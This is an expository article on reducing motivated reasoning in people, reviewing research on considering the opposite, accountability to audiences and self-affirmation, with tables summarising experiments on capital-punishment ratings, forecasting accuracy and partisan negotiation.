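# Debiasing motivated reasoning: considering the opposite, accountability and self-affirmation

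## Motivated reasoning and the instruction to consider the opposite

Motivated reasoning is reasoning steered by a wish to reach, or avoid, a particular conclusion. A smoker who finds a flaw in every study that links cigarettes to disease reasons this way, and so does a voter who trusts a flimsy poll because her candidate leads in it. Social psychologists have tested several remedies. They have asked people how they would judge if the evidence pointed the other way ("consider the opposite"), told them to expect to justify their judgments to an audience (accountability), and had them write about a value important to them before showing them unwelcome evidence (self-affirmation). "Consider the opposite" is the easiest to administer because it can take only one sentence of instruction.

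Much of the field's vocabulary comes from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), a review that distinguished accuracy goals from directional goals. Someone with an accuracy goal wants the correct conclusion, whatever it is, while someone with a directional goal wants a particular conclusion. According to Kunda, both kinds of goal work by influencing which memories, beliefs and rules of inference a person applies to a problem. People use the strategies they consider most appropriate when they want to be accurate, and the ones most likely to yield the conclusion they want when they have a directional goal.

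People draw the conclusion they want only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. A student who hopes to do well at university may recall more past successes than failures, work out a theory of why her temperament suits academic life, and believe she has considered the matter fairly. Kunda, borrowing a phrase from earlier researchers, called this an "illusion of objectivity". The student doesn't notice that she has searched only part of her memory, or that she would have recalled different facts if she had wanted a different conclusion.

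Confirmation bias is distinct from motivated reasoning, although the two often overlap in practice. It means seeking, interpreting or weighing evidence in favour of a hypothesis one already holds, whether or not one wants it to be true. A doctor who suspects cancer and reads every ambiguous scan as cancer shows confirmation bias even while hoping to be wrong. Greenwald, Pratkanis and colleagues (1986) found it in phenomena as varied as selective memory and self-fulfilling prophecy, and concluded that preliminary hypotheses have a "decided advantage" in judgment.

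Experimenters have trouble separating the effects of motivation from those of prior belief. Critics in the 1970s argued that every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning could be explained without motivation, since people may reach self-serving conclusions because their existing beliefs make those conclusions plausible. The same problem affects studies of debiasing. A supporter of the death penalty usually wants it to deter murder and also expects that it does. If a prompt to consider the opposite makes her reason more fairly, it may have corrected her expectation without changing what she wants to be true.

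### The bias that needed correcting

The death penalty is the field's standard test case because of an experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*. They argued that people with strong opinions accept confirming evidence at face value and criticize only the evidence against their view. Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, reran the experiment and described its procedure in detail.

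Lord and his co-authors surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48 with firm, consistent views on capital punishment, half of them for it and half against. Each student read two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. One study followed murder rates over time and the other compared states. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so that each method supported some students' views and contradicted others'. For each study, a student first read a card with only the result and reported any change of mind. The student then read a description of the method and criticisms made to look published, rated how well done and how convincing the study was on scales from −8 to 8, wrote a short explanation, and again reported any change of mind.

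The average ratings, with those from the rerun in 2014, were as follows:

| Rating | Supporters, 1979 (24 people) | Opponents, 1979 (24) | Supporters, 2014 (50) | Opponents, 2014 (68) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well conducted: study finding deterrence | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
| Well conducted: study finding none | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |
| Convincing: study finding deterrence | 1.4 | −2.1 | 4.00 | −1.54 |
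| Convincing: study finding none | −1.8 | 0.1 | −0.10 | 0.68 |

Supporters in 1979 rated the study that agreed with their view as 3.1 points better conducted than the other. Opponents favored the study on their own side by 1.8 points, though they rated neither highly. This tendency to rate evidence as stronger when it supports one's existing view is called biased assimilation. It was found again 35 years later in an online sample, at about the same size. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, examined how it arises. Their participants spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, worked harder to refute them, and consequently judged them weaker.

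The 1979 paper's more famous claim, that opposing sides move further apart after seeing the same mixed evidence, has held up less well. Supporters said the evidence had left them 1.5 points more in favour of capital punishment, and opponents said they had moved 1.7 points against it. Lord and his co-authors took this as attitude polarization, but both figures are people's own reports of how they had changed. In four studies, Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) also found self-reported polarization and substantial biased assimilation. According to Guess and Coppock, no replication that compared attitudes measured before and after has found polarization. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that genuine polarization happens but is infrequent, and that some apparent cases are people who started out neutral and worked out a moderate position.

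Guess and Coppock also object that everyone in the 1979 experiment read the same mix of evidence, so there was no control group. When they randomly assigned people to different doses of evidence, both camps tended to move toward the evidence they read. Even among people with extreme starting views, each study finding no deterrence lowered belief in deterrence by about 0.3 points on a seven-point scale. People can evidently call a study poor and still learn something from it. The bias that debiasing methods try to correct is therefore well established in how people rate evidence, but the support for it is much weaker in what they end up believing.

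The original data also hint that the bias enters when people read a study's details, perhaps because the details give them something to criticise. After seeing only the bare results, supporters and opponents both shifted towards the death penalty if the result was favourable and away from it if it was unfavourable. They diverged once they had read about methods and criticisms, and by then supporters reported that even the unfavourable study had moved them 0.7 points *towards* capital punishment. However, the 2014 participants had already begun to diverge at the results stage, so the original pattern is only suggestive.

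### The 1984 experiments

Five years after the original study, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tried to correct the bias. They blamed several errors of social judgment on the same failure to consider possibilities that conflict with one's current beliefs. Francis Bacon had noticed this failure centuries earlier. If they are right, getting people to consider those possibilities should help more than urging them to be unbiased.

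Lord and colleagues ran two similarly designed experiments with 150 participants. In one, they returned to biased assimilation of new evidence on social issues. In the other, they studied impressions of personality, where the error lies in how people test a hunch. Someone who has heard that a new acquaintance is outgoing may ask only about parties the acquaintance has enjoyed. Nearly everyone has enjoyed some party, so the answers will seem to confirm the hunch whether or not it is true.

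The researchers told some participants to be as fair and unbiased as possible. They gave others the more specific instruction to consider how things would look if the opposite were true. For evidence on a social issue, this means asking whether one would have rated the same study the same way if its results had supported the other side. The researchers also prompted this strategy indirectly, with materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. In both experiments, getting people to consider the opposite reduced the bias more than telling them to be fair.

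Participants in psychology experiments often try to please the experimenter, and the fairness instruction, "be unbiased", made it plain how to do so. If this explained the improvement, the fairness group should have improved most. The version that relied on materials is further evidence against this explanation, because it gave participants less advice to follow.

Kunda cites the study as one of several in which urging people to be accurate failed to remove a bias, and her theory suggests why. Wanting to be accurate helps only if people have a better strategy, recognise it as better, and can recall it when they need it. Someone under the illusion of objectivity already thinks she is being fair, so if she is told to be fair she will carry on as before, perhaps more carefully. Asking her to imagine the results reversed gives her something new to do.

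Suppose a supporter of the death penalty reads the comparison of states from the 2014 version of the materials. The researchers took ten pairs of neighbouring states, one with capital punishment and one without, and found a higher murder rate in the capital-punishment state in eight of the ten. She gives the study a low mark, saying that ten pairs is a tiny sample and another ten might have come out differently. She then asks herself what she would have said if eight of the ten pairs had shown a *lower* murder rate in the state with the death penalty. If she would have been impressed, the sample size was not her real objection. She can either raise her mark for this study or lower the mark she would have given the study with the opposite result. The prompt requires only that she judge the same method the same way in both cases.

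Some objections legitimately apply to only one of the two results. A reader might argue that states with a serious murder problem are more likely to keep the death penalty. That would explain why a study found more murder in states with the death penalty, but it would not explain away the opposite result. Someone who applied the test mechanically would reject this good argument. Likewise, someone with strong independent grounds for a belief has some reason to suspect the method of a study that contradicts it. The prompt catches objections that apply equally to both results but occur to the reader only when she dislikes the actual one.

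### Why the prompt might work

The most developed explanation is that the prompt brings contrary reasons to mind. It comes from research on anchoring, the tendency of numerical estimates to drift towards a number that people have just considered. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer, 2000) begins with the question of whether the average German car costs more or less than 40,000 marks. People test whether it costs exactly that by recalling facts that fit, such as the price of a Mercedes. Those facts then come to mind most easily when they make their own estimate. Thinking of reasons why the number might be wrong makes the neglected facts just as accessible, so the estimate rests on a more balanced sample of what the person knows.

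A review of debiasing methods by Axt and To (2024), *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, lists two other mechanisms: the prompt may increase uncertainty, and it may weaken the habit of judging an outcome likely because it is easy to imagine. On the uncertainty account, a person becomes less sure after noticing that things could be otherwise, even if no particular counterargument persuades them. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people list arguments against an answer they had just chosen, and this lowered their confidence that the answer was correct. That result is consistent with either mechanism.

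People may instead take the prompt as a hint that they have gone too far, and bring their ratings closer together. Suppose one of two studies is sound and deserves a 6 on the scale from −8 to 8, while the other is poor and deserves a −4. A reader who likes the poor study's conclusion gives it a 3 and gives the sound one a −1. If she responds to the prompt by rating both at the midpoint, 1, she would count as unbiased on the 1979 measure, even though she still cannot tell a good study from a bad one. Better reasoning would have moved her ratings towards 6 and −4, which are more extreme than the ratings she started with.

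Experiments on the 1979 pattern cannot easily show whether considering the opposite helps people judge evidence better or only makes their ratings more equal. The researchers rotated methods and results so that the two studies were equally good on average, which means that equal ratings count as the right answer however a participant arrives at them. A sharper test would vary the quality of the evidence and check whether considering the opposite helps people detect the differences.

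### From opinions to prices and suppliers

Anchoring is a hard test for any corrective because the usual ones fail. Mussweiler and his co-authors cite earlier experiments in which neither a prize for the best estimate nor an explicit warning about the anchor's influence reduced the effect. They also describe an American experiment in which participants compared the chance of a Republican winning the next presidential election with the last two digits of their social security number, then estimated that chance. Anchoring disappeared among participants who first gave a reason against the anchor, but persisted among those who gave a reason in line with it or no reason at all.

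In their own first study, Mussweiler and colleagues had an experimenter drive a ten-year-old Opel Kadett to the workplaces of 60 car experts (44 mechanics and 16 dealers), all with more than five years in the trade. He said that his girlfriend had dented the car and that he wasn't sure it was worth fixing, then asked what the car was worth. He also gave his own guess as an anchor, 2,800 marks for half the experts and 5,000 for the rest. An independent expert had put the price at 3,300 marks for selling the car to a dealer and 4,500 for buying it from one, so each guess was 500 marks outside the reasonable range. Half the experts had to give arguments against the guess before naming a figure. Doing so reduced the anchor's effect on their estimates, even with the car in front of them. A second study, in the laboratory, found that anchoring and considering the opposite have additive effects.

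The researchers worried that politeness might explain this. A mechanic may not want to insult a potential customer by naming a low price, and a request for objections gives him permission to name one. They therefore planned to check whether the correction grew with the number of arguments an expert produced, which would not be expected if politeness were the cause. Splitting the difference is harder to rule out, because one anchor was too low and the other too high, so any move towards the middle was also a move towards the right price.

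The mechanics also had no obvious stake in the guess being right. The prompt's success with anchoring supports the idea that it corrects one-sided retrieval, whatever made it one-sided, but provides little evidence about whether it works when people strongly want a conclusion to be true.

More recent results in a business setting are modest. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (2024) reports an experiment that tested the technique on ratings of a supplier. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated the supplier's cost performance at 5.75 on average, against 6.21 for those who did not (*d* = 0.33). The effect size *d*, like its close relative *g*, is the difference between two group averages measured in standard deviations. A *d* of 0.33 means that the average person who considered the opposite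 gave a lower rating than roughly 63% of those who did not. The stated likelihood of reusing the supplier was also lower, at 68.2% against 73.5% (*d* = 0.31). Service ratings barely changed, and for quality the text gives two incompatible results, a fall and no change. The significance tests are one-sided, and none of these differences would pass the 5% threshold on the usual two-sided test.

### How many reasons, and whose

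Asking people for more contrary reasons can increase their bias. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker showed this in *When Debiasing Backfires* (2002), which studied hindsight bias, the feeling after an event that one could have seen the outcome coming. They asked people to list either two or ten ways in which a historical conflict might have ended differently, and those who had to list ten showed more hindsight bias. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people seem to take the difficulty as a sign that the alternatives were never very likely. The result is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the accessibility account, which predicts that people with more contrary reasons in mind will be less biased. It also suggests that anyone using the technique should ask for only a few reasons.

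One way around this difficulty is to give people the arguments. Siebert and Siebert (2023), in *Effective mitigation of the belief perseverance bias after the retraction of misinformation*, studied beliefs that persist after the evidence for them is retracted. Participants read about a research study and then learned that it was invented. In the counter-explanation condition, which follows a technique by the psychologist Craig Anderson, the researchers pointed out that the opposite hypothesis might be true, gave one argument for it as an example, and asked participants to write at least three more. In the counter-speech condition, they supplied three arguments and asked participants to take time to consider them and think of others. A third group received awareness training, which explained the bias and how it can distort opinions.

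A follow-up paper, *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024), reports that counter-speech and awareness training both outperform another of Anderson's techniques, in which people invent explanations for both possible hypotheses. This is only weak evidence that giving people reasons works better than asking them to produce their own, because the techniques also differ in timing. People do Anderson's exercise before they read the misinformation, whereas Siebert and Siebert gave theirs afterwards.

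The effect of a debiasing technique may also depend on who uses it. Zenker and colleagues (2016) tested a reason-giving technique on legal decisions, using scenarios involving a defendant's prior conviction and a witness. It slightly reduced bias among Swedish professional judges but increased it among 372 lay judges.

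## Accountability: having to justify a judgment to others

Considering the opposite helps only when people remember to do it. Someone who expects to defend a judgment to a critic has an ongoing reason to look for objections, because otherwise the critic may find them first. The psychologist Philip Tetlock and his co-workers did much of the research on this kind of accountability. They found that it can make people more self-critical, more conformist or more stubborn, depending on the audience and on when people learn that they will have to justify their judgment.

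In Tetlock's model, people want the approval of those they answer to and prefer not to think harder than they have to. If they know the audience's views and have not yet taken a position, the easiest way to win approval is to agree. If they don't know the audience's views, they try to anticipate objections from several directions and weigh them before settling on a view, which Tetlock calls preemptive self-criticism. People who have already committed themselves would look weak if they changed their minds, so they put most of their effort into justifying their position, which he calls defensive bolstering. Accountability therefore encourages something like an accuracy goal when the audience's views are unknown and people have not yet committed themselves, and a directional goal otherwise.

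Two experiments that Tetlock published in 1983 suggested this pattern. In one, on political attitudes, according to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a later essay by Tetlock, people who expected to justify themselves to someone they knew was liberal or conservative shifted their stated positions towards that person's, but their thinking became no more complex. People who knew nothing about the other person's views did not shift their positions, but thought in more complex ways.

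In the other experiment, participants judged a murder case. People who read evidence in sequence tend to give too much weight to whatever comes first. Tetlock and Boettger (1989) report in *Accountability: A Social Magnifier of the Dilution Effect* that accountability eliminated this primacy effect and improved recall of the evidence. However, it reduced the primacy effect only among participants who knew before reading the evidence that they would have to justify their verdict. Those who found out afterwards had presumably already interpreted the later evidence in light of the earlier evidence.

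### Three cases in one experiment

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, tested the whole model at once. They asked 325 people about affirmative action, capital punishment, a freeze on nuclear weapons and tuition fees at the University of California. They promised some participants anonymity. They told the others to expect a taped discussion in which they would have to justify their opinions to another participant. They described this partner as consistently liberal or consistently conservative, or gave no description. Some participants wrote down their thoughts on each issue before marking their opinions on a scale, and the rest marked their opinions first. The partner would see the marked opinions, but the researchers told everyone that the written thoughts were confidential.

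Two scorers rated the thoughts from 1 to 7 for "integrative complexity", which depends on how a person argues, whichever side she takes. A participant who wrote only that capital punishment is barbaric scored 1. One who felt that some crimes deserve the death penalty, but also worried about executing an innocent person, scored 3 for recognising two considerations without connecting them. One who connected them, for example by supporting execution only for especially vicious crimes in which guilt is beyond doubt, scored 5.

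The averages were as follows, with higher opinion scores meaning more liberal views on a seven-point scale:

| Audience | Complexity, thoughts first | Complexity, opinions first | Opinion, thoughts first | Opinion, opinions first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 | 4.80 | 4.64 |
| Views unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 | 4.68 | 4.50 |
| Liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 | 5.49 | 4.71 |
| Conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 | 4.37 | 4.67 |

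Among people who wrote down their thoughts before marking their opinions, those accountable to an unknown audience thought in the most complex way, scoring 0.49 points (about 0.9 standard deviations) above the anonymous group. Those accountable to a known liberal or conservative moved their opinions towards that person's. Among people who had already marked their opinions, accountability made thinking simpler whoever the audience was, and an unknown audience lowered complexity by 0.25 points.

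Some of the results surprised the researchers. Recording an opinion anonymously did not simplify participants' thinking, so commitment seems to have this effect mainly when people expect to justify the opinion. Participants also shifted towards a known audience's views only if they had written out their thoughts first. They could have told their partner what he wanted to hear without that preparation, so Tetlock and colleagues concluded that they had tried to see the issue from his perspective and had partly adopted it. This conformity is harder to detect than flattery because the person may sincerely believe the view she has adopted.

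The improvement was also modest in absolute terms. Even the most self-critical group averaged 2.05, well below the 3 given to a participant who stated two competing considerations. None of the four issues had a correct answer, so although people thought in more complex ways, the experiment could not test whether they reached better conclusions.

### One analyst, three audiences

An intelligence analyst has to estimate the chance that a foreign government will test a long-range missile within six months. When she opens the file, she already knows that her boss has been predicting a test all year, and the ambiguous satellite images look to her like preparations. A pause in fuel deliveries might suggest that no test is planned, but it occurs to her that the government could be hiding its intentions. She puts the chance at 80% and believes her estimate.

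Now suppose she learns, before she opens the file, that a panel will question her about her estimate, but not who will be on it. She has to be ready for someone who thinks a test is imminent and for someone who thinks the activity is routine maintenance, so she looks up how often similar activity has preceded a test. It had done so in fewer than half of past cases. She writes 45% and lists the observations that would change her mind.

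If the panel calls her in only after she has published the 80% estimate and six months have passed without a test, she will prepare for its questions by collecting reasons why the launch has merely been delayed. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, mention this defence, in which forecasters insist that they were fundamentally right and just off on timing. A tougher panel would probably make her more defensive. The agency would do better to tell her about the panel before she starts, or to have someone who did not write the estimate review it.

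### What kind of audience helps

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews experiments on when accountability reduces bias, makes no difference or makes bias worse. The conditions that favour self-critical thought are demanding. People need to know they will be accountable before they see the evidence, since otherwise they may already have a position to defend. They must not know what the audience thinks, or they can just agree with it. The audience should care about accuracy, because people will give confident or entertaining answers if those are what it rewards. It should also know enough about the subject to spot a weak argument, and be interested in how people reached their judgment rather than in a specific outcome.

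People must also accept that the audience is entitled to ask for a justification. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that they need to respect the audience, and added that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, point out that people react badly to controls that treat them as lazy or incompetent. They think even small changes in wording may matter, such as asking people to "defend" their views rather than to help the researchers understand them.

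Most workplaces fail to meet at least one of these conditions, because employees usually know what their superiors want to hear. In *Do the Right Thing*, Brown (1999) ran a simulated meeting about advertising copy with professionals from several agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to emphasise the information most acceptable to the people they answered to, even if it was not the most accurate.

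Lerner and Tetlock also considered whether accountability changes how people think or only what they say. The evidence suggests that it can do either. The murder-trial experiment is hard to explain if accountable people only became more careful about what they said, because they could have been just as careful after reading the evidence. In the 1989 study, accountable people wrote down more complex thoughts even though the researchers had promised to keep them confidential. In the 1983 attitude study, however, people moved towards the views of a known audience without thinking in a more complex way, which looks more like a change in what they were willing to say.

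Most of these experiments measured errors that people can make without wanting a particular conclusion, such as giving too much weight to first impressions. Tetlock and Mellers do cite two experiments on motivated reasoning itself. In one, accountability curbed people's tendency to rate themselves too favourably, and in the other, it made people take evidence against their hypothesis more seriously.

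### Irrelevant details and failing projects

Trying hard to consider everything can make a judgment worse if much of the information is worthless. Tetlock and Boettger showed this with 160 undergraduates, who predicted the grades of a student called Robert. Some learned only that he studied either 3 or 31 hours a week. Others also learned that he played tennis or racquetball a few times a month, described himself as cheerful and had never dated anyone for longer than two months. In a pretest, at least 80% of raters had judged each of these details useless for predicting grades. People still tend to make less extreme predictions when such details accompany a useful fact, which psychologists call the dilution effect.

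Accountability made the dilution effect worse. Participants who expected no interview predicted a grade average 0.58 points away from the university's norm of 3.0 when they knew only Robert's study hours, and 0.32 points away when they had also read irrelevant details. Among participants who expected to explain themselves in a taped interview, the gap shrank from 0.62 to 0.11. When Robert was said to study 31 hours a week, this meant their prediction fell from roughly 3.6 to 3.1, so those who read the irrelevant details almost ignored the one relevant fact. A second scenario, about whether a psychotherapy patient was likely to be a child abuser, produced the same pattern.

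Fear of sounding extreme does not explain this, because accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others when the extra details were relevant and supported the same conclusion. Their written thoughts suggest that they were working too hard. One took Robert's short relationships as a sign of emotional instability, which would hurt his grades, and another decided that anyone who played sports must have plenty of energy for studying. Accountability had given them a reason to use all the evidence but no better way of telling which evidence was useful. This is consistent with Kunda's theory, in which wanting to be accurate helps only people who have a better strategy available.

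Tetlock and Boettger also considered whether the participants had made a mistake at all. People seldom mention irrelevant facts in conversation, so a participant could reasonably infer that the researchers had included the tennis for a reason. The researchers had warned everyone that the information might not be useful, but the warning may not have outweighed that assumption. If participants did reason this way, the effect should be weaker where nobody has selected the details, though in briefings and case files someone usually has.

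Accountability may also keep people committed to failing projects. In a business simulation by Fox and Staw (1979), decision-makers put the most additional money into a failing policy when they had little job security and answered to a sceptical board. The model predicts this, since they were defending a decision they had already made. However, Sluga notes in *Hour of Judgment*, a 2021 dissertation on accountability, that a later study failed to replicate the effect of accountability on such escalation. The evidence that commitment makes people's reasoning more one-sided is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes them put more money into failing projects.

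### Answering for the method or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for process (how they reached a judgment) or for outcome (whether it turned out to be right). Laboratory researchers have generally preferred process. Patil and colleagues list experiments in which process accountability produced better-calibrated probabilities and less escalation of commitment than outcome accountability did. One proposed reason is that people feel safer, and so think more flexibly, if they know a defensible method will protect them from blame for bad luck. Another is that a demand for good results includes no guidance on how to achieve them.

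Patil and colleagues find two flaws in this evidence. Participants under process accountability usually didn't know which methods their evaluators approved of, so they were in effect facing an audience with unknown views. Employees usually know the approved procedure and may simply conform to it. The experimenters also tended to offer process-accountable participants an interview about their reasoning, whereas those accountable for outcomes often got only a cash bonus for good results. The interview may have made people feel respected, which could explain some of the benefit of process accountability.

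The advantage of process accountability also depends on the task. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which process accountability improved judgment when the right answer was a simple sum of separate cues. It gave no such advantage when the cues interacted and people did better by comparing each case as a whole with cases they remembered. *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen, 2017) reports no benefit in either kind of task. Having to justify a judgment only made participants less confident in it.

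Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, compared process and outcome accountability over ten months in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a research agency of the US intelligence community. They randomly assigned 1,850 forecasters to one, the other or both, and gave everyone the same 90 minutes of training. Forecasters could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a given date, and could update their answers as often as they liked.

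Forecasters accountable for outcomes received scores for accuracy alone. For those accountable for process, half the score depended on habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from fellow forecasters, who rated how useful the person's written reasoning was and how well it applied the training. A hybrid group received both scores, equally weighted.

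The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and what happened. It runs from 0, which is perfect, to 2. Someone who gives 75% to an event that then occurs scores 0.125, and someone who always says 50% on yes-or-no questions scores 0.5. When Chang and colleagues averaged the forecasts within each group, they obtained these scores:

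| Accountable for | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 |
| Both | 0.297 |
| Process | 0.330 |

The process group's error was about 19% larger than the outcome group's (*d* = 0.23). Among individual forecasters, the difference was smaller (0.018 points), and the hybrid group was about as accurate as the outcome group. Individuals in the process and outcome groups were about equally accurate at first, but those in the outcome group were more accurate on later questions.

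This growing gap may explain why the tournament contradicts the laboratory studies, most of which lasted a single session and gave people little chance to learn from their mistakes. Forecasters accountable for outcomes received an accuracy score whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. The process group saw how its questions turned out but did not get detailed accuracy scores until the season ended. The groups therefore differed in both incentives and feedback, and it is unclear how much each contributed. The experiment is a good reason to prefer outcome accountability where questions resolve quickly and clearly, as they also do in the public predictions and bets that some rationalists make. Many of the political and moral questions that people reason about most defensively never resolve that way.

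The tournament also cannot show how much accountability helps compared with none. A group with no accountability scored 0.411, against 0.282 for a comparison group accountable for outcomes. But the first group also received no feedback, and the researchers acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched.

The one clear advantage of process accountability was that it made people better at explaining themselves. Other forecasters changed their own forecasts 10.6% of the time after reading comments from the process group, compared with 9.9% for the hybrid group and 8.2% for the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group had written the comment. The hybrid regime therefore kept most of the accuracy of outcome accountability and most of the persuasiveness of process accountability, although Chang and colleagues tried only an equal weighting of the two.

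## Self-affirmation: reducing the threat that evidence poses to self-worth

Considering the opposite and accountability push people to reason more carefully, but neither changes what they want to believe. Psychologists use self-affirmation to weaken that wish by securing people's sense of worth. The idea comes from Claude Steele, who argued in 1988 that people have a basic need to see themselves as good and competent, and resist information that threatens this self-image.

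Suppose a town councillor who campaigned for a tram line for ten years reads a study which found that it hasn't reduced traffic. She takes pride in having been right about the tram, so the study threatens her opinion of herself as well as her opinion about transport. She can defend herself by finding fault with the study. But in Steele's theory one source of self-worth can make up for another, so she can also think about something unrelated that matters to her, such as her friendships. If she feels secure as a good friend, admitting a mistake about the tram threatens her self-worth less, and she has less reason to attack the study.

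This prediction is not obvious. *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence* (Cohen, Aronson and Steele, 2000) notes that earlier researchers had found people with high self-esteem harder to persuade, presumably because they trusted their own beliefs more. On that view, boosting the councillor's self-worth should make her more stubborn. The simplest form of cognitive dissonance theory also gives no reason to expect a benefit, because it holds that her discomfort comes from the clash between her belief and the study, which thinking about her friends does nothing to resolve.

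### The writing task and the experiments of 2000

Cohen, Aronson and Steele first tested the theory on 72 students with strong views on capital punishment, the issue used in the 1979 experiment on biased assimilation. Each student completed a writing task disguised as a memory exercise, then read an invented four-page report that argued against his or her position. Students in the affirmation group recalled three or four occasions when the value they had rated highest in an earlier survey, such as their sense of humour, had been important to them and made them feel good about themselves. They then wrote a short story about one of those occasions. The control group listed everything they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. The researchers chose a dull control task because students tend to turn almost any writing about themselves into an affirmation. The researchers left religion and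 family values off the list of values because those might be relevant to capital punishment.

Affirmed students responded more favourably to the report on a combined measure of their beliefs about capital punishment and their opinion of the report's authors. However, their overall attitude moved 1.74 points towards the report on a 13-point scale, compared with 1.56 in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

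The researchers suspected that the affirmation had been too weak, so they used a stronger one on 80 new students. After a test of reading other people's gestures and expressions, the experimenter asked the affirmed students, with feigned suspicion, whether they had taken it before, then told them they had scored in the top 5%. The control group took the same test but received no score. This time affirmed students moved 1.93 points towards the report on a seven-point scale, compared with 1.25 for the control group. About 62% of affirmed students moved by at least two points, compared with 40% of the control group. The researchers had also cut the questionnaire to little more than the attitude question, so the stronger affirmation may not be the only reason the result differed.

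In the first two studies, a student who had become more gullible would have counted as less biased. The third study is a better test because its 64 participants, all firmly for or against abortion rights, read a debate with strong arguments on both sides. Half first affirmed themselves by writing about their most important value, and the rest wrote about why their ninth-ranked value might matter to a typical Stanford student. On nine-point scales, unaffirmed students rated the debater on their own side 1.74 points above the opponent, while affirmed students rated their own side's debater only 1.00 point higher. Most of the change came from harsher ratings of their own side's debater, which gullibility cannot easily explain. Affirmed students also reported a smaller gain in confidence in their views from the debate.

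Correll, Spencer and Zanna (2004) found that affirmation made people more open to persuasion mainly when the arguments were strong, which is further evidence that it does not make people gullible. However, *Affirmed Yet Unaware* (2009) cites work by Briñol and colleagues in which affirmation made people process information less thoroughly.

### When identity is salient

If people defend a belief because it is part of who they are, affirmation should help most when they have that identity in mind. Cohen, Sherman and colleagues tested this in three small experiments in *Bridging the Partisan Divide* (2007). The affirmed participants wrote about living up to an important value. The others wrote about a time they had failed to live up to one, hurt someone or let someone down.

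The first experiment involved 43 students who considered themselves patriotic. They filled in a questionnaire and then read a report that blamed American foreign policy for helping to create the conditions behind the September 11 attacks. One version of the questionnaire was about standing up for one's values, and the other was about being rational and objective.

In the second experiment, 35 students who supported abortion rights negotiated over a restrictive abortion bill with an actor posing as an opponent. If they failed to agree, a more conservative committee would probably write a harsher bill. Some of the students had first filled in a form stating what they truly believed the bill should contain. In the third experiment, 39 participants only imagined negotiating over the same bill. The researchers told some of them that the best negotiators stand up for what they believe in, and told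 the rest that the best negotiators see the other side's perspective and make reasonable compromises.

| Outcome | What the researchers emphasised | Affirmed | Threatened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to the report (1–9) | Convictions | 6.40 | 5.22 |
| Openness to the report (1–9) | Rationality | 5.70 | 5.96 |
| Concessions in the negotiation | True beliefs | 7.43 | 3.94 |
| Concessions in the negotiation | Nothing further | 4.45 | 5.56 |
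| Restrictions accepted | Commitment to a cause | 10.23 | 8.05 |
| Restrictions accepted | Compromise | 7.91 | 11.11 |

Affirmation made people more open when they were thinking about their convictions, but had no reliable effect when they were thinking about rationality or simply about the negotiation. When compromise was the stated ideal, it made them less willing to make concessions. Cohen, Sherman and colleagues argue that the effect reversed because affirmation frees people from the need to uphold whichever identity the situation has made important. Someone who wants to see herself as a committed partisan then feels freer to concede a point, while someone who wants to see herself as cooperative feels freer to refuse. On this account, affirmation doesn't reduce closed-mindedness in every situation, because it can also remove a motive to compromise.

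The experiments had only about ten people in each condition, and the gain under "commitment to a cause" would not be significant at the 5% level on a two-sided test. None of the experiments had a neutral control group, so the 3.5 extra concessions in the second might mean that affirmation made people more flexible, or that recalling a time they had hurt someone made the comparison group more rigid.

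### Competing explanations

Researchers agree more about how to administer affirmation than about why it works. The simplest explanation is that it raises self-esteem. In the abortion study of 2000, students who felt better about themselves showed less bias, while mood was unrelated to bias. But affirmation raised self-regard only slightly (7.15 against 6.79 on a nine-point scale), a difference that could be due to chance. Cohen, Aronson and Steele also cite evidence that people with high self-esteem are just as defensive as others unless something first reminds them of their strengths.

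Crocker, Niiya and Mischkowski (2008) proposed that writing about values reduces defensiveness by directing attention away from the self. People often write about friends and family, and in the 2008 experiments this aroused feelings of love and connection, which statistically accounted for smokers' greater acceptance of information about the dangers of smoking. The experiment in *Using self-affirmation to increase intellectual humility in debate* (2023) gives this idea mixed support. Affirmed participants showed somewhat more intellectual humility than the control group (*d* = 0.27). They reported feeling much more empathic (*d* = 0.80) and more giving (*d* = 0.50), but hardly more loving (*d* = 0.09). They also felt sadder and less content, so a pleasant mood can't explain their greater humility.

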